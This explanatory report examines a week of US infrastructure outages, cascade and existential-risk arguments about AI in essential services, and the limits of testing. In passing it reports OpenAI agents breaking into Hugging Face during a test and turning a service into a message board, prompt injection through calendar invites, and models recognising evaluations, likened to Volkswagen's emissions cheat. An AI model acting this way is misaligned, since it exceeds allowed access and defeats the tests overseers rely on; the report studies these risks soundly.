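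Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested another possibility, that AI which writes and corrects its own code might overload old systems not built for such rapid change. Profile.ru called this a hypothesis, and it does not match Bedford's account of the router.

### The theory of AI-driven patching

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a more indirect connection. He said AI can find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, so companies and agencies have to install patches immediately and often all at once, which strains systems not built for that pace. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expected outages to continue for several months for the same reason.

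Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. In the week of the outages, Google warned that attackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it without human help. A company that delays a patch to test it is therefore exposed to attackers who have learned about the flaw from the patch itself. India's computer emergency team reported that in one criminal campaign, AI tools had cut the time between a break-in and its effects from days to a few hours.

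Hurried patching is also a plausible cause of outages. In an invented example, 100 companies each install ten patches a month, and one patch in a thousand causes a major outage, so together they average one such outage a month. If AI triples the number of patches, and less testing doubles the risk of each, they average six. The outages increase even though no AI system has touched the companies' computers, and each company may have been reasonable to patch quickly.

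But there is no public evidence that any of the November outages followed an urgent security patch. According to the testimony, the FAA's outage involved a router that was part of a planned replacement of copper lines begun in 2025, not a security patch. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) first described a network update that caused a reboot and a crash, but Bedford's more detailed explanation has replaced theirs.

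Microsoft's defect dated from July, four months before the failure, and could have arrived with a security fix, but the company did not say so. JPMorgan did not explain where its bug came from. Apple's internal update might have been a patch, and the NSA's maintenance might have included patches, though "scheduled" and "routine" suggest work planned in advance. The theory is still possible for these organisations and for United, but nothing published supports it.

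Clayton attributed the outages to organisations "patching and upgrading" old systems. His explanation fits several of the outages and seemed to give the theory further support, but it does not show that AI forced anyone to hurry. A patch corrects a flaw, often under time pressure, while an upgrade such as the FAA's new fibre can follow a schedule set years earlier.

### Whether six failures in a week can be chance

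T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause, such as a supplier, an update or AI. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against cyber-attacks, wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence" and that AI was making it easier for hackers to attack many customers. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all six, but would not rule it out.

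Nobody can calculate how improbable the week was without knowing how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently and at a steady average rate, a standard formula, the Poisson distribution, gives the chance of six or more in one week. The averages in this table are hypothetical:

| Outages in an average year | Chance of six or more in a given week | How often such a week would occur |
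|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0003% | Once in about 5,900 years |
| 50 | 0.05% | Once in about 40 years |
| 100 | 1.4% | Once in about 17 months |
| 200 | 19% | Once in about five weeks |

Marlin would be right if the usual number of outages is 20 a year, but not if it is 100. The number depends on which organisations one includes and how much disruption counts as an outage. With hundreds of large banks, airlines, technology companies and government agencies in the United States, 100 a year does not seem absurd.

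The count of six also depends on which outages journalists chose to report. After Microsoft's failure and the ground stop, they were looking for more outages, and readers were ready to see a pattern. United's brief delay would probably have received little attention in another week. If it and one other failure are excluded, four remain. At 50 outages a year, a week with four or more would occur about once in 14 months, while a week with six or more would occur about once in 40 years.

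The known details do not suggest a shared component. The FAA's trouble started in its own telecommunications network and JPMorgan's in the bank's own equipment. NSANet has no connection to the public internet, so a fault that spread online could not easily have reached it. WSKG's *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that federal officials and Microsoft saw no sign of a link between the email outage and the ground stop. Several of the organisations had recently changed their systems, but such changes are a common cause of outages in any week. The season could also have contributed, since many companies avoid system changes over the holidays and may hurry to finish them in November.

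Chance and AI-driven patching are compatible explanations. If faster patching has raised the number of major outages from 50 a year to 100, a week with six of them would occur about every 17 months instead of once in 40 years, even with no connection between the six. Testing Warner's and Krebs's theory therefore requires counting outages over many months and recording whether a security patch came just before each one.

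## Whether connected failures could become a catastrophe

The connected failures of 2024 to 2026 stopped flights, spoiled food and delayed an ambulance, but people repaired most of the damage within hours or days. Several researchers fear that a larger failure of the same kind could become a catastrophe. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is entering many essential services, such as electricity, health care and transport.
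2. The links between these services are fast, and nobody has mapped them well.
3. Each service needs the others in order to recover.
4. A failure could therefore spread faster than people can repair it.

The conclusion does not establish how bad the result would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a civilisation-scale disaster from three kinds of permanent loss: humans die out, society can never rebuild, or people lose all real influence over their future. A month without electricity across a continent would be a catastrophe and might kill many people, but the survivors could rebuild. The four steps lead at most to a disaster of that kind, so a claim of permanent loss needs another argument.

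### How quickly AI is entering essential services

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as judging who may reoffend, and most used decades-old statistical methods.

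One example is a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on doctors having already recognized the condition. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which slows adoption.

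Slow adoption helps only if the early stages reveal the problems of the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove itself in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. Waymo's cars did this over many years of development, yet their requests for human confirmation, which had worked in small power cuts, failed in a large one after the fleet had grown. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had put them to use.

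*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Australia's national science agency, reports by contrast that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than they are developing ways to check them. Some of this use is unofficial, as when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot, and a regulator who counted only approved systems would miss it. But asking a chatbot for advice does not give it control of a power station, and the review acknowledges that public evidence is uneven across sectors.

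The first premise is therefore partly true, but it may matter less than it seems. Connected systems failed in Virginia and Arkansas without AI making the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the task is to show how AI changes the likelihood, size or speed of such failures, or people's ability to control them.

### Fast links and rare, very large failures

Some links already carry failures too fast for people to intervene. Many of Virginia's data centres disconnected within seconds, before any operator could have telephoned them. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI will create more links of this kind. A wrong output can pass between programs almost at once, while a physical failure may take hours to pass from one service to another. In one of their hypothetical sequences, an attacker corrupts a forecast of electricity demand, the grid operator schedules the wrong amount of generation,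 protective switches disconnect lines, and several services lose power.

Part of the second premise is that nobody has mapped the links well. The review supports this. It reports that operators often cannot inspect the AI models they buy, and that tools for listing everything a model depends on are immature. A water company and a railway could rely on the same model without either knowing it.

There is much less evidence that AI failures spread between services. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 deal with new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 deal with failures that cross from one system to another. Thapa and colleagues call the empirical evidence "sparse" and say this is because such cascades are hard to observe. The figures count publications, so they can't show that cascades are rare.

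*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) predicts that AI will produce "tail risks", meaning losses that are very unlikely but very large. Its reason is that AI systems and their surroundings resemble other complex systems, such as financial markets, in which many parts interact and a small change can have a disproportionate effect. One of its examples is an AI system that controls the water used to cool data centres. If those data centres also run AI systems, a fault in the water supply could disable those systems too.

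A simple model shows how losses can be both rare and extreme. Suppose each failure randomly causes *r* others on average. As long as *r* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *r*) failures, including the first. With *r* = 0.5, the average is two, and a cascade of 100 practically never happens. With *r* = 0.9, the average is ten, but about 41% of cascades stop at the first failure and 73% contain five or fewer, while nearly 2% contain 100 or more. After 20 cascades, an operator would have about a 70% chance of never having seen one that large, and might reasonably think the system is safe.

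Whether connected failures become a catastrophe depends a good deal on how close real services come to *r* = 1, and complexity theory does not provide that number. In Virginia in July 2026, the first wave of disconnections caused a second about 0.37 times as large. That is well below 1, but it describes one event in one industry. The ratio between industries could be lower, because hospitals have generators and banks have second suppliers, or higher, if those backups share a weakness. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

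### What would make an outage last for months

Repairs slow down when the repairers need the services that have failed. Suppose a power company needs 10 hours of work to restore power to a region, its crews coordinate by mobile phone, and the phone masts have batteries for eight hours. Without phones the crews work half as fast, so the last two hours of work take four and the outage lasts 12 hours. If the damage is twice as bad, the company needs 20 hours of work. The first eight go normally and the other 12 take 24, so the outage lasts 32 hours, more than two and a half times as long as before.

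This effect alone extends a failure from hours to days. A failure lasting months would probably require something worse, such as damaged equipment, lost repair skills, or a long loss of power and communications together.

Software can damage equipment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. The CrowdStrike failure was easier to repair because it left the hardware intact, and technicians only had to delete a file. A large power transformer often takes a year or more to replace, so an attack or fault that ruined dozens of them would take much longer to repair.

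In December 2015, attackers hacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. Power was back within about six hours because engineers still knew how to work without automation, and drove to the substations to operate the switches by hand. Some of the automation stayed out of service for much longer.

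AI may erode such skills. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the legal right and physical access to switch off an AI system, but can't do so because nobody can do the work any more. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found early evidence of a milder effect among doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The doctors also still found most of what they had found before, so any loss of skill was far smaller than one that would leave nobody able to restart a service.

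When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the whole island lost electricity and about 95% of its mobile phone sites stopped working. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than normal by the following February, a figure that covers all the storm's effects, not only the outages.

The third premise therefore has good support, and Maria shows how deadly a long failure of several services can be. But the storm had knocked down the lines, and crews had to rebuild them. A software failure could probably last as long only if it also destroyed equipment on a large scale, or if people had forgotten how to run the equipment without it. Puerto Rico could also get crews and supplies from the mainland, but nobody could send them if a failure affected every region at once.

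### Perrow against the high-reliability school

Even if all three premises hold, skilled people might still stop failures before they spread. Researchers have argued about this since the 1980s. Charles Perrow thought that accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling, partly because he believed that an organisation could not meet the opposite demands of the two properties. Staff need freedom to improvise when parts interact in unexpected ways that no rulebook covers, but they need drilled responses under central control when a fault spreads in seconds and leaves no time to improvise.

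A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, and had people check each other's work. They also dealt with Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority as conditions changed. A carrier follows a strict chain of command in quiet periods, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

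In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school, since the military had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident, but the archives contained records of many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

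Without the alarm, which was itself a safety device, a bear in Minnesota could not have triggered a launch of aircraft in Wisconsin. Sagan concluded that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail, and that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected. La Porte replied that Perrow's theory and his own group's were not really rivals. His group had described how some organisations come close to avoiding accidents, but had never claimed that any could avoid them altogether.

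Both theories are hard to test. A follower of Perrow can explain a clean record by saying the accident has not happened yet. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that had done well, so their studies cannot show how many others did the same things and failed. Each side could cite the US ground stop of November 2026 as support, which involved air traffic control, one of the high-reliability researchers' own examples. A single router disrupted most of the country's regional control centres, but controllers still brought every aircraft down safely.

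The theories may agree more about an Internet of Everything than about aircraft carriers. The habits that the Berkeley group admired depend on people who train together and can see the same deck. A carrier has such a crew under one captain, but nobody commands the electricity company, the data centres, the software suppliers and the hospitals together. After the ground stop, the agency, its contractor and the router's manufacturer could not agree on who had been at fault. Each company can adopt the habits internally, but nobody is in charge of dealing with failures between companies.

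### Collapse through many small failures

A catastrophe might also build gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to a permanent disaster. In the "decisive" route, an extremely powerful AI system suddenly ends or cripples civilisation. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms, such as cyber-attacks, misinformation and the loss of trust in institutions, weaken society over years until a modest shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

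The second route also ends with a triggering event, but that event explains little of the catastrophe, because a healthier society would have survived the same event. The two routes also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes sudden cascades that move faster than people can respond but result from weaknesses that built up beforehand.

If Kasirzadeh is right, each disruption should leave society less able to handle the next. The evidence for this is mixed. People have often learned from failures. For example, US exchanges added price bands for individual shares after 2010, and CrowdStrike began releasing its settings files in stages. In Virginia, though, data centres kept disconnecting from the grid at the same time, and the loss of demand in 2026 was more than twice as large as in 2024. The grid withstood each loss, so its resilience had not obviously declined. The shocks had grown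 because more data centres had connected before anyone required them to stay connected during a disturbance. Growing shocks could also bring a society to Kasirzadeh's threshold, even if its resilience stayed the same.

Kasirzadeh leaves locating that threshold to other work. Until it is known, nobody can say how much of society's resilience the failures so far have used up, and no number of successful recoveries could prove the hypothesis wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios in general and calls their forecasts "rather unlikely". One such scenario assumes that people hand society's decisions to AI systems and never challenge them, but people do object, as San Francisco's mayor did when robotaxis blocked the city's fire engines. Another assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources.

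In reply to Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual harms deserve more attention than a sudden takeover, but think such harms, though extremely serious, are "unlikely to be existential". They give no probability because they see no record of similar events from which to calculate one. For the same reason, their confidence that society will adapt is also a judgement.

### Which safeguards would still work

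Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability either. For each possible disaster, they ask how the harm would spread and which safeguards would remain once it had begun. Cutting a link can stop a cascade but not a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several systems. The number of safeguards therefore matters less than whether they share a weakness. A hospital with five emergency procedures that all use the same mobile network could lose all five if that network fails.

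Disconnecting an AI system that has been placing wrong orders may not stop the harm, because suppliers' programs may already have acted on those orders. If a hospital also relies on the system, disconnecting it may do more harm than leaving it on.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. In their formula, the risk of a permanent loss through catastrophe is

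*P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*),

where *Q* is the chance that people avoid a permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. The risk of losing control gradually, without any catastrophe, has to be added. With an invented 2% chance of catastrophe and a *Q* of 95%, the result is 0.1%. Halving the chance of catastrophe and halving the chance of not recovering would each bring it down to 0.05%, so spare transformers and trained staff can be worth as much as prevention.

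The formula also shows that the total risk can fall even when recovery becomes less likely. Suppose better safeguards prevent most of the milder catastrophes, so that the chance of a catastrophe falls from 2% to 0.5%. Those that remain are worse on average, so *Q* drops to 88%, but the total risk still falls from 0.1% to 0.06%.

The main policy disagreement is about timing. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early, on incomplete evidence, when a failure could spread quickly. The burden of a precaution is usually about the same whether it is taken early or late, while the harm from waiting can multiply, as it does when a government delays its response to an epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough in advance. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens, for example through early-warning systems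 and better defences for infrastructure. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because many services would then depend on the same few models.

Precaution and resilience overlap a good deal. A rule that data centres must stay connected through brief voltage dips is a precaution that also makes the grid more resilient. The two approaches conflict when a precaution would keep a useful system out of service, such as an AI program that balances a power grid better than its operators do on ordinary days. If a failure would last only an afternoon, the grid company can learn from it and improve the program, but if a failure could destroy transformers, the company needs evidence that the program is safe before switching it on.

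## What testing before deployment can show

Before deploying a new system, a company usually runs it many times and counts the failures. A long run without failures proves less than people tend to assume, especially about rare failures and systems that will later connect to something new.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, which for small *p* means *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

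That is enough for a program that suggests recipes, but commercial aircraft need far more. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures at about one per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

Testing more copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

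Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough either. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Regulators can certify aircraft software because engineers study how it works as well as testing it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know is that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the odds that it will run for another *n* are only even. If engineers are already 95% confident from examining the design that it has no faults, the same *n* hours support a forecast of about 10*n* hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't at present understand machine learning this well, because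 its inner workings come from training examples and are opaque. They would rather put simpler, well-understood parts around the AI to catch its mistakes.

### Why a new connection cancels the result

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the conditions the tests sampled. For it to hold in use, testers have to draw their trials at random from the situations the system will encounter, and those situations have to stay similar over time. Connecting the system to something new violates both assumptions.

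Suppose an assistant that reads email has handled 3,000 test requests without a mistake, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Its owner then connects it to the front door lock, and 5% of requests now involve the lock. None of the test requests involved it. If the assistant mishandles one in five of the lock requests, its overall failure rate is 1%, ten times the earlier limit. The tests cannot rule out that it mishandles all of them. The owner may not notice that the test result no longer applies, because the assistant's software has not changed.

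The same thing happens when the change is at the other end of a link. When a supplier updates the lock, it changes the conditions the assistant works under, and the assistant's maker may not know. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns the department's testers of the underlying problem, listing unknown performance in untested scenarios among the difficulties of AI components.

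Connection also makes trials less independent. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout, but they all relied on the same remote assistants, so this was only one trial of whether the fleet can cope with a blackout. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 300 city-wide blackouts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

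### Thirteen tests in place of 1,024

Testers can create rare combinations of conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. A word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) show in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that 13 well-chosen tests cover every on/off combination of any three effects.

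So few tests are enough because each one covers many combinations at once. Ten settings form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight on/off combinations, for 960 in total. A single test fixes all ten settings, so it covers one combination in each of the 120 groups. Eight tests would be enough if no two tests repeated a combination, and in practice 13 are enough. The number of tests also grows slowly as settings are added. Twenty connected systems form 1,140 groups of three, and testing one group a day would take more than three years. If each system is simply on or off, a few dozen tests can cover all the groups. But someone has to connect all 20 systems in one place to run those tests, and the systems may belong to 20 different owners.

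Covering groups of three makes sense only if failures seldom depend on more than three conditions. NIST began investigating this in 1999. In a NASA database system, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. Across all the kinds of software NIST examined, including medical devices and web browsers, no failure depended on more than six conditions. Kuhn and colleagues therefore warn that the popular practice of testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

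These figures come from failures that people had noticed and explained. A failure that needs nine conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so these studies would tend to miss it. The method also covers only the factors that the tester lists. The router flood that halted US departures in November 2026 apparently needed about four conditions, well within the rule, but a tester would have had to include a damaged fibre line among the factors to find it.

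### Where learning systems and people strain the method

An ordinary program with a fault triggered by low pressure and high volume together fails whenever both occur, but a learning system may fail under a given combination of conditions for one photograph and not for the next. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and altered the spelling or layout of the questions in five ways. Each change had four strengths, which gives 400 combinations of picture and text changes per question. One model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained misread letters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

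For the two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, Wan and Wang selected the questions that had survived each change on its own. Between 26% and 29% of these failed on at least one combination of changes. On average, these vulnerable questions failed on fewer than ten of 400 combinations. A set of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

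This is consistent with NIST's rule. The experiment had four factors, the type and strength of each change, and NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where reliability matters. Covering combinations of all four here meant running all 400 tests, so the method no longer reduced the number of tests.

Testing every combination of conditions is also a poor way to estimate how often a learning system will fail in use, because rare conditions count as much as common ones. Suppose a car's software detects 99% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 80% on foggy nights, which make up 1% of its driving. Its overall detection rate is 98.8%, but a test set with equal numbers of both would show 89.5%. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports such a mismatch in an experiment with an object detector, whose combinatorial test results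 never reproduced its developer's quality figures. The lower figure is still useful for finding weak spots if it isn't treated as a forecast.

People are even harder to represent in a table of settings, because they may respond differently to the same request depending on how many requests they have already seen. Testers also need to know the right answer for each test, which Kuhn and colleagues call the most glaring difficulty even for ordinary software. Two sensible owners may disagree about that answer, for example when an assistant has to choose between saving energy and keeping an empty house warm.

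### Searching the control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for dangerous interactions on paper before anyone builds the system. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. As Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) explain in *STPA for Software Systems*, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who controls what and what information comes back to the controllers, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

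Take a home assistant that controls a heating system. The loss to prevent is that someone falls ill or gets hurt. The assistant sends commands to the thermostat, and it receives room temperatures and the family's calendar. Google, which has used STPA since 2020, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe action | Heating example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The assistant leaves the heating off during a frost while someone is at home |
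| The action is wrong | It sets a baby's room to 30 °C |
| The timing or order is wrong | It starts the boiler before a technician has refilled it |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It leaves the boiler on full for two days |

The analysts then look for causes in four places. For the cold house, they might find these:

- The assistant's decision: the calendar shows the family on holiday, so the assistant saves energy, but the grandmother has stayed behind.
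- The information it receives: the thermometer hangs beside the oven and reads too high.
- The path of the command: the Wi-Fi drops and the command to start heating gets lost.
- The heating itself: the electricity supplier's program is holding the boiler down to relieve the grid.

Separate tests of the calendar, the assistant and the boiler could all pass and still miss the first and last causes. A thermostat that keeps the room above 12 °C, whatever the assistant or the supplier commands, would protect against three of the four causes. The badly placed thermometer would give the thermostat a wrong reading too, so protecting against that cause requires a second sensor.

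Google found a similar flaw in the design of a system that puts road closures on Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent Maps only the differences. If the message closing 25th Street got lost, the next comparison would show no change, because the street was on both lists, so the system would never resend the message. Drivers would continue to see an open road even though every component had worked as designed. Klein and colleagues estimate that finding and fixing the flaw on paper took about 26 hours of engineers' time, compared with months if it had reached the public.

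An outage at Google in 2021 shows why feedback deserves as much attention as commands. A program that trims unused computing capacity received a figure that was far too low for an important service, so it planned a cut that would leave the service without enough capacity. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The cut then took effect and the service failed. Google says STPA has since helped it anticipate problems like this in many systems, and that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios.

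Those are Google's own results, and a count of what a method found doesn't measure how much it missed. STPA depends on people including the right things in their diagram of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call hazard analysis an inexact science and trace many failures to analysts drawing the system boundary too narrowly. If the diagram of the heated house leaves out the strangers who can send calendar invitations, the analysis will miss prompt injection. AI agents make this problem worse because they can add connections themselves. OpenAI's agents turned a service for obtaining software into a message board, a link that no diagram drawn beforehand would have included.

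### Joint simulation and deliberate faults

Engineers can also connect models of several infrastructures and run them together. US national laboratories developed a program called HELICS for this purpose. It synchronizes separate simulators, such as those of a power grid and a telephone network, and lets them exchange data as they run. Engineers can then simulate a winter storm or a software failure without putting real systems at risk.

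Simulations can find dangers, but they can also correct mistaken fears, as Korkali and colleagues did for the coupling between power and communication networks. However, a simulation can only show the effects of what its builders include, and Virginia's grid planners did not have the data centres' settings for responding to voltage dips.

Fault injection avoids part of this problem by deliberately breaking something in the real system. The film-streaming company Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Netflix later rehearsed losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited those rehearsals.

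Rehearsals test only the faults that people are willing to inject. For years, Facebook had rehearsed for outages by taking data centres and whole regions offline. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during maintenance cut the links between all its data centres, and its services were unavailable for about six hours. Facebook wrote afterwards that it had never rehearsed losing the entire network connecting them. Such a rehearsal would have risked causing a similar outage.

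Causing a fault on purpose is riskier when it would affect other organisations. Testers can't cut the power to a third of San Francisco to see how robotaxis behave, but Waymo could put 30 cars on a closed test site and delay every answer from its remote assistants by 20 minutes. In the heated house, a tester could cut the Wi-Fi just after the assistant turns the boiler on and check whether the boiler ever turns off.

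### Many agents in one test

Testing one AI agent thoroughly reveals little about what a thousand will do together. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers and other agents sell on behalf of businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer that arrived, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. Their choices also got worse as the market grew. Testers could not have found the first problem with only one buyer and one offer, and they would have underestimated the second in a small market.

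Tests also need a realistic number of agents. In the simulated share market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, crashes went from occasional to certain as more traders joined. It is therefore safer to test with several numbers of agents, including some above the planned number, and look for a point where behaviour changes.

Both studies used invented customers, goods and prices. Real owners will change their agents' instructions when they lose money, and their competitors will respond. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a failure is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often it will happen.

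A large test can also become dangerous itself, as one did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who tests agents together needs to plan for containment failures.

### Whether only real use reveals these failures

Sceptics of testing can point to failures that never appeared in a laboratory. One example is the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they controlled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to swing back and forth, and then settle down again. Because little happened during the smooth periods, the controller received too little information to keep its internal model accurate, and the model drifted until control was lost. The swings then supplied enough information to correct the model. The paper says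 designers had no way of predicting this, because it happened only when the controller ran the real plant.

A common answer to the limits of testing is to make the first real use small and reversible. In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike's faulty file went to all customers at once; a staged release would have limited the crashes to the first few computers. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Google describes a settings change that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes and that a staged release could have contained. The document also recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple way to undo a risky change quickly.

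Staged release can also miss failures. The 3/*n* rule applies to each stage, so a first stage of 1,000 homes without trouble is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 homes in a million. Failures that depend on the number of homes, such as a surge from home batteries all charging at once, may not appear until the last stage.

A fault can also pass through every stage of a release while it is dormant. In May 2025 Google added new code to its cloud for checking customers' quotas, releasing it one region at a time. No failures appeared, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On 12 June someone entered such a policy. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds instead of in stages, and services failed in many regions at once.

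Bloomfield and Rushby express the idea of limiting early exposure statistically. An aircraft type needs a billion safe hours over its whole life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence in perhaps 100,000 safe hours is enough for that year. With good evidence from the design, reaching that confidence takes only about 10,000 hours of testing. Each safe year then supports confidence in the next, when more aircraft fly. Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's planning, objects to this approach where it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is strong prior evidence that the system is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby say machine learning lacks such evidence, so an AI system's first users would be taking a risk that nobody has bounded in advance.

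Limiting exposure also does not help if the harm cannot be undone. A company can restore a deleted appointment, but it cannot undo an ambulance's 40-minute delay. Exercises with emergency services let people practise for such cases without causing harm. In an exercise, San Francisco's dispatchers could have called Waymo's hotline 30 times in one afternoon, about as often as they did in the blackout, and would probably have learned that it could not handle the calls.

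An exercise achieves little unless someone acts on its findings. In July 2004 officials in Louisiana spent eight days planning for an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, when the plans for evacuating people without cars were still unfinished.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as it will in use. Even software without AI can break this assumption. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

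Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people. Both did better when the material showed an agent using tools than when it showed a plain conversation. This is a problem for anyone testing connected systems, because a tidy inbox, an invented company and a network with no outside connections are all clues that the situation is a test.

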